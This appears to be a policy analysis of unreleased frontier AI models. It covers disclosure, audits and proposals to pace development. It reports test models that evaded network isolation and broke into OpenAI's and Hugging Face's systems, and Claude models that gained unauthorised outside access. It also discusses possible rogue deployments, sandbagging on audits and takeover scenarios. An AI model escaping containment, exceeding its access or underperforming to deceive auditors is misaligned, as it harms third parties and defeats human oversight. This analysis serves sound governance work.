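| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, 24 February 2026 | About 50 organisations on 7 April; a public model of the same class on 9 June | 6 weeks; 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | A model of the same family, July 2026 | 3 September | More than a month |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 15 July 2026 | None planned | – |

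These are minimum delays, because a company may have had the model for some time before the first known date. The gap in capability can also be large even when the delay is short. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points, but in March Anthropic was holding back a much bigger jump than that.

Anthropic revealed Model 2 on 14 August, in a regular report on the risks of its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release. In June, Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so it probably finished Model 2 in the five weeks before 15 July.

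The size of this step depends heavily on the test. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a broad set of general skills because it didn't need them for internal work. If he is right, a limit based on a general index would be least reliable for the models that companies build to speed up their own research.

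Published results can also reveal a strong internal model. When OpenAI announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, outsiders learned one thing the model could do, but not how often it failed or how good it was at anything else.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that month, played a smaller part.

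The incident shows that a model can do harm even if it is never released, and limits on customers don't prevent this. A limit on training compute might not have helped either, since the research model was similar in scale to Sol. The problem first appeared in a milder form, which gave OpenAI warning signs weeks earlier, but the people in charge of the response didn't understand them.

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's unreleased model because it attacked another company. If it had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of it. Hugging Face first reported an attack by unknown AI agents. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, but it did not name the unreleased one and gave only a basic overview, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full technical account came out five weeks later, on 26 August.

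A company may not know what its own models have done, either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, before that model's release. Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed and that it came across while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Even an honest developer's disclosures can therefore be incomplete, and a request from outside may prompt it to look again.

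### System cards and risk reports

System cards are the most detailed regular source on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described the model's benchmark results as a "striking leap". This showed outsiders that the step was large, but it was published six weeks after Anthropic's staff had started using an early version. Companies usually don't write system cards for models they never release.

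Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, partly fill this gap. Each describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic must include an internal model if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research than those in a previous report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

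A model that just misses one report could go unreported for about seven months, because that report can take up to 30 days to come out and the next can come up to six months later. A separate rule is meant to prevent such delays by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when its staff start using the model.

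Both rules also depend on Anthropic's judgement of risk, so a large step in capability wouldn't trigger them if the company thought the step added little danger. That judgement is getting harder to make. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

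Still, the reports are valuable. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask about Model 2, and the company had no legal duty to describe it in such detail. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much in them that it could have withheld.

Outside reviews of the reports come even later. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than two months.

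The next review had a similar delay. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A delay of about 16 weeks leaves outsiders little time to act on an early warning.

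### Outside assessors

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the public could not use. Each company also gave METR the models' unedited chains of thought and private information about monitoring and the pace of progress. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think the agents could have made such deployments hard to shut down.

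The exercise covered whole companies and didn't depend on a release, and a check on internal steps would have to do both. But the terms were weak. A company could leave secretly at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the report which company's internal models were furthest ahead of its public ones.

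METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. It still depends on their cooperation, and it acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected the design of the pilot and some of its decisions.

For METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the August report. Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

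Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for an outside organisation, have better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

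METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first big report under the company's new arrangement, and it shows the limits of such access. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. METR could describe most of the redacted evidence in general terms. However, it said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading.

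### Disclosure laws and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders some legal rights to information about internal models. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries, and developers need to publish a report on a model only when they release it.

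SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines under the Act will reach $1 million for a first violation. But neither law requires developers to disclose how much more capable a new internal model is than the last. The laws may not apply to the riskiest models either. McCandlish pointed out that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

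SB 53 could still help enforce a limit. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised that no internal model would be better than the last by more than a certain amount, breaking that promise would be illegal. The company could remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

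Politicians can also question companies, though they may not get answers. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. In a second letter, on 2 September, he complained that the company's reply hadn't addressed this question or included the logs he wanted.

Employees know much more than outsiders. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, to accept anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

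The number of people who know about a secret matters a great deal:

chance that someone reports it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 200 people know about a hidden model and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten know, it is about 10%. It would be hard to hide a model that a whole company uses every day, as Anthropic's staff used Model 2. A small team could more easily hide a model that only runs experiments. Staff would also need to know how large the step was, and most never see the test results.

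### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can count data centres, track chip sales and measure electricity use, but they can't turn these figures into a precise estimate of the size of one training run. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but wouldn't discuss its architecture.

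Suppose OpenAI used exactly 100,000 chips for a training run. If each chip can perform 1 to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run achieved 30% to 50% of that speed, and it lasted 30 to 120 days, it used about 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest. Nobody could use a range this wide to tell whether a company had kept to a 2-fold or 4-fold limit.

Outsiders don't know how many chips a company used to train a secret model. They can estimate the company's total computing power, which sets a maximum on what it could have trained. But a company with a million chips could do far more than one frontier training run, so the maximum is too high to be useful.

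### Checking a promise about internal steps

If any developer promised today that no internal model would score more than 5 ECI points above the last, the public could not verify it. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic might be able to do so there, if their access covers every model, but there is no sign that anyone has comparable access to all the leading developers.

The hardest part would be making sure the list of models is complete. An auditor would need records of all the company's large training runs, including exploratory ones, and would have to check them against the use of its chips. An auditor who could account for 97% of the company's computing could still miss an entire frontier model. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, running at 40% of that speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 3%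 of that total, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶.

The auditor would also have to test each model independently, with good tools and enough run-time compute, because a company near its limit would want a low score. AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to reveal deliberate underperformance, and having AI auditors search the company's research for attempts to train models to underperform. It thinks auditors should have the same access as privileged employees. For simpler rules about how a company divides its compute, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh enough.

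Even with full access, the measurement would be imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5's public ECI score extends about 2.5 points either way. If two models have independent errors of that size, the difference between them is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. An auditor who measured a step of 3 points couldn't be sure it was below a 5-point limit, but could be confident it was below 10. If the measured step were 8 points, like the one to Mythos Preview, the auditor couldn't be sure it was below 10. Running more tests on both models would narrow the range.

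Timing is less of a problem. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. An auditor could test the model during that wait, so the company would learn whether it had broken its promise before it started to benefit from the model. If rules required public release before internal research use, other outsiders could run tests too.

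A company could state that every step in the last quarter was below the limit without revealing how it trained its models. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, that it could help rivals, would therefore not apply to such a statement. The company would, however, have to give up the right to delay the statement or keep it from the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* already proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on how much AI is speeding up the growth of their internal models' capabilities. That evidence could naturally include the size of each internal step, which embedded assessors could start recording now, before any limit exists.

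## Proposals to slow every developer at once

Automated research makes a limit on capability steps harder to keep, because developers reach the limit sooner each time. Anthropic's safety policy counts 81-fold growth in effective compute in one year as double the speed of a 9-fold baseline, since two 9-fold rises in a row make 81. The time a developer takes over one step is

months per step = 12 × log(size of step) / log(growth per year)

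A 4-fold step takes about 7.6 months at the baseline speed and 3.8 months at double speed. If a round of tests takes a month in both cases, the time left for repairs falls from 6.6 months to 2.8. A developer that finishes a model every six months at either speed has the same time for repairs, but its steps grow from 3-fold to 9-fold.

A step limit with a minimum interval would prevent both problems, but a developer that adopted one when its rivals did not would soon fall behind. A rival working at twice its speed would erase the typical seven-week lead in seven weeks. Most proposals for dealing with automated research therefore cover every frontier developer, and most of them limit the rate of progress rather than the size of each step.

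### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The letter had 1,324 signatures, up from 1,171, when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only conspicuous absence.

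Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It had used almost the same words in 2023 about limiting the growth of compute.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not propose a speed, a date or an event that would trigger a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate, because it let people who disagreed about whether to slow down now sign anyway. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called the wording too soft. He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2% to 20% chance of collapse and others more than 90%, and said that people would close such a bridge immediately. Mowshowitz is probably right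 that harsher wording would have lost signatures. But a government could do everything the signers asked by funding research on verification, without ever slowing AI development.

The companies have a legal reason to involve the government, because competitors that agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms anyway.

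### What Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted

Anthropic argued in June for the option to slow or pause AI development so that society and alignment research could keep up, according to 闻乐 (2026) in *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手*. Commenting on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one developer would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

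The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Berkowitz reports that Altman, who endorsed the essay, also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do.

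At the end of November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his company's wish in June to have the option of a temporary pause. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

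### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed proposals for a binding American rule. It drew up four options in about a week after the letter and calls them tentative. The group would start with the simplest option and move towards those that work better but are harder to run, using only one of the middle two.

| Rule | What it limits | What auditors check |
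|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Level | That all computing power serves outside customers |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Rate | How the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| AI research only with models at least nine months old | Rate, by limiting the level of the research tools | Which models do AI research |
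| A maximum risk per month | Level, depending on the safeguards | The risk of the company's future operations |

None of the four caps the step from one model to the next.

Under a pause, a company couldn't train anything, because it would have to leave idle any chips that weren't serving customers. Frontier capability would stay roughly where it was. The company could partly get round the rule by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Both would add to the compute overhang and allow a larger first increase in capability once the pause ended. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until a rule that permits training is ready.

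Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company would use 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. That 5% would have to cover training, experiments and the AI agents that do research. Regulators would not need to decide which research counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay for all the work itself but have to share the results with its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some approved secrets, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked.

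A company could also pay a friendly outside firm to generate training data with its model, count this as serving a customer, and buy the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check the rest. The government would raise or lower the shares after measuring how capable the internal models are.

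In the project's model, the rule takes effect at a point called Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The model assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Development takes much longer in the projection, but most of the extra time comes while capabilities are relatively low. The project would prefer the extra time to come later, when a slowdown is most valuable.

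A fixed percentage also becomes looser as companies buy chips. If a company now uses half its compute for research, a 5% limit would cut its research compute tenfold. But if its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be back to the old amount in two and a half years. The limit also leaves room for large training runs. For a company with a million modern chips, 5% is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations every 90 days, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A company that did such a run would have little compute left for the experiments that make it worthwhile, so its progress would slow, but it could save up its findings and make one large jump in capability.

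**The nine-month rule.** This is a much longer version of the wait that Anthropic has adopted. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the three versions compare as follows:

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Frontier progress during the wait |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule, 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 points |
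| AI Futures Project, nine months | 10.5 points |

A gap of 10.5 points is nearly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company finishes a model every three months, the earliest model each one could help build would be the fourth after it, instead of its immediate successor. This would weaken the feedback that speeds up automated research. It would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. Companies would also have a reason to release each model to the public before using it for research, reversing the usual order, in which they use models internally first.

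In the project's projections, progress under this rule is faster than under the division of compute at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels. The rule has little effect if automated research doesn't speed up progress much, so people who doubt there will be a large speedup have less reason to object.

Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with practice, but exceptions for safety research and monitoring would let companies pass off restricted research as exempt work. A company could also keep improving a nine-month-old model's tools and giving it more run-time compute, making it better at research than its age suggests.

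Under a risk limit, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. A company could advance quickly if it had a strong case that doing so was safe, and it would gain from choosing safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have to withdraw that model, whereas a general slowdown would leave the model in use.

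The project illustrates the limit with the scenario Gan also used, in which 18 months of full-speed progress carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the rule could cut this chance to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, without losing the lead over China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

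A monthly limit adds up, though. If r is the monthly risk per company, n the number of companies and m the number of months, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

If three companies each run a 1% monthly risk, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the 18 months to 30, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to set the limit at about 0.6% a month. The AI Futures Project expects the monthly risk to be lower in the early stages and higher later.

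Companies would try to persuade the assessors that their models were safe, and the project admits it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. The project considers the risk limit the best of the four if governments implement it well, but warns that a poor version could take the place of rules that are harder to game.

### Caps and taxes on research compute

Another 2026 proposal would limit the total amount of compute each company uses for research, with three layers:

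- a hard cap on research compute, meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned models
- a tax below the cap that rises with use, meant for harms that grow gradually
- a cap on the compute in any single training run, in case a company evades the other two

Because AI researchers run on chips, a cap on research compute also limits how many of them a company can employ.

Unlike the AI Futures Project's 5% limit, the hard cap gets stricter relative to the industry as companies grow. A company with a million chips may use 50,000 for research under either rule. If it has 6.25 million chips two years later, the 5% limit allows 312,500 and the cap still allows 50,000. As the company grows under the cap, more of its chips therefore become available for a sudden jump if the rule ends.

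The compute tax would make companies give up their least valuable experiments first. If an experiment needs $2 million of compute and is worth $3 million to the company, a 100% tax raises its cost to $4 million and the company drops it. If the same experiment were worth $50 million, the company would still run it. The tax would therefore slow progress by less than it cuts compute, and a rich company could decide to pay it, which is why the proposal also includes a hard cap.

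The first two layers slow progress. The third is the part of the AI Futures Project's plan that comes closest to limiting how much each model improves on the last, although better algorithms would still allow large improvements. A company could evade all three layers by disguising research as customer service or moving it to another firm, so auditors would have to classify its work much as they would under the other plan.

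Its proponent doubts that slowdowns are desirable now, but wants the rules ready in case that changes. The proposal would address mass unemployment by taxing the use of highly capable models rather than slowing development, because the number of jobs lost depends more on how widely companies use AI than on how fast it improves.

### Objections and replies

One objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that China may also want to develop AI safely and might slow down too, and that the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. It estimates that using that lead wisely, up to about a year, would substantially reduce the risk. The weak point is deciding when to return to full speed, because American officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with export controls.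 Mowshowitz supports the three bills Amodei backs to restrain China, and agrees that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions.

These controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese critics can point out that American companies want a joint slowdown while denying China the chips to compete. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But a treaty would have far greater benefits than a domestic rule. The AI Futures Project thinks it could provide years or even decades of extra time. Each side would still need ways to find the other's hidden data centres. If a crisis came before those methods were ready, both might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

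**People would lose the benefits of AI during a delay.** Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes this loss seriously. For society as a whole, a delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose someone looks ahead 50 years and values each year of advanced AI equally. A one-year delay loses 2% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers by more than about two percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would end them all. But it would still harm patients who would have been cured in the lost year.

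Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises a related objection, that people need hands-on experience with AI to build defences against its misuse. The objection applies to rules that restrict access to models. The 70% rule would instead require companies to offer more of their computing power to customers, who would get more practice with existing models.

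**Governments could abuse the power.** The AI Futures Project concedes that its risk limit is the easiest to abuse. A hostile government could pressure the assessors to find one company dangerous, and nobody could prove bias in a judgement call. A rule about shares of compute treats all companies alike, and auditors can more easily catch an official who lets a favoured company break it. The worry is realistic, because in June the US government forced Anthropic's best models offline over an ability that, by Anthropic's account, much weaker models also had.

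Letting the companies set the pace is also a problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, also wants the pace decided democratically, and thinks this requires much more public information about what companies train and use internally.

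**Nobody can estimate the risk reliably.** Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%. If they are weighted equally, the average is 1.8% and the company breaks a 1% limit. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the average is 0.7% and the company may proceed. The choice of weights would then matter as much as the evidence. The AI Futures Project notes that existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't put a number on the risk. The compute rules therefore look like the safer place to start, even though they measure the danger less directly.

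**The slowdown could come at the wrong time.** The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right at around the Automated Coder stage, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting today would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. An early start might use up the American lead, but governments that wait may change their minds or recognise the critical point too late.

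Gan's calculation favoured a pause at the very beginning and found that a late one adds risk. Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what happens during a slowdown. Gan assumed that researchers learn nothing about safety while their unused compute accumulates, whereas the project expects capable AI to do a great deal of safety research in that time. A late slowdown is therefore a good idea only if companies do that research. A trial now could help show whether they would, and the project recommends starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%.

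### Governments by December 2026

No government had limited the pace of frontier AI by early December. The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, it announced an executive order and an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

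Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Even if they were binding, the audits would not limit how much more capable each new model could be, though they would make such a limit easier to enforce.

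After a summit with President Xi in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A hotline could help contain an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not slow development in either country.

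In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to work together, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.
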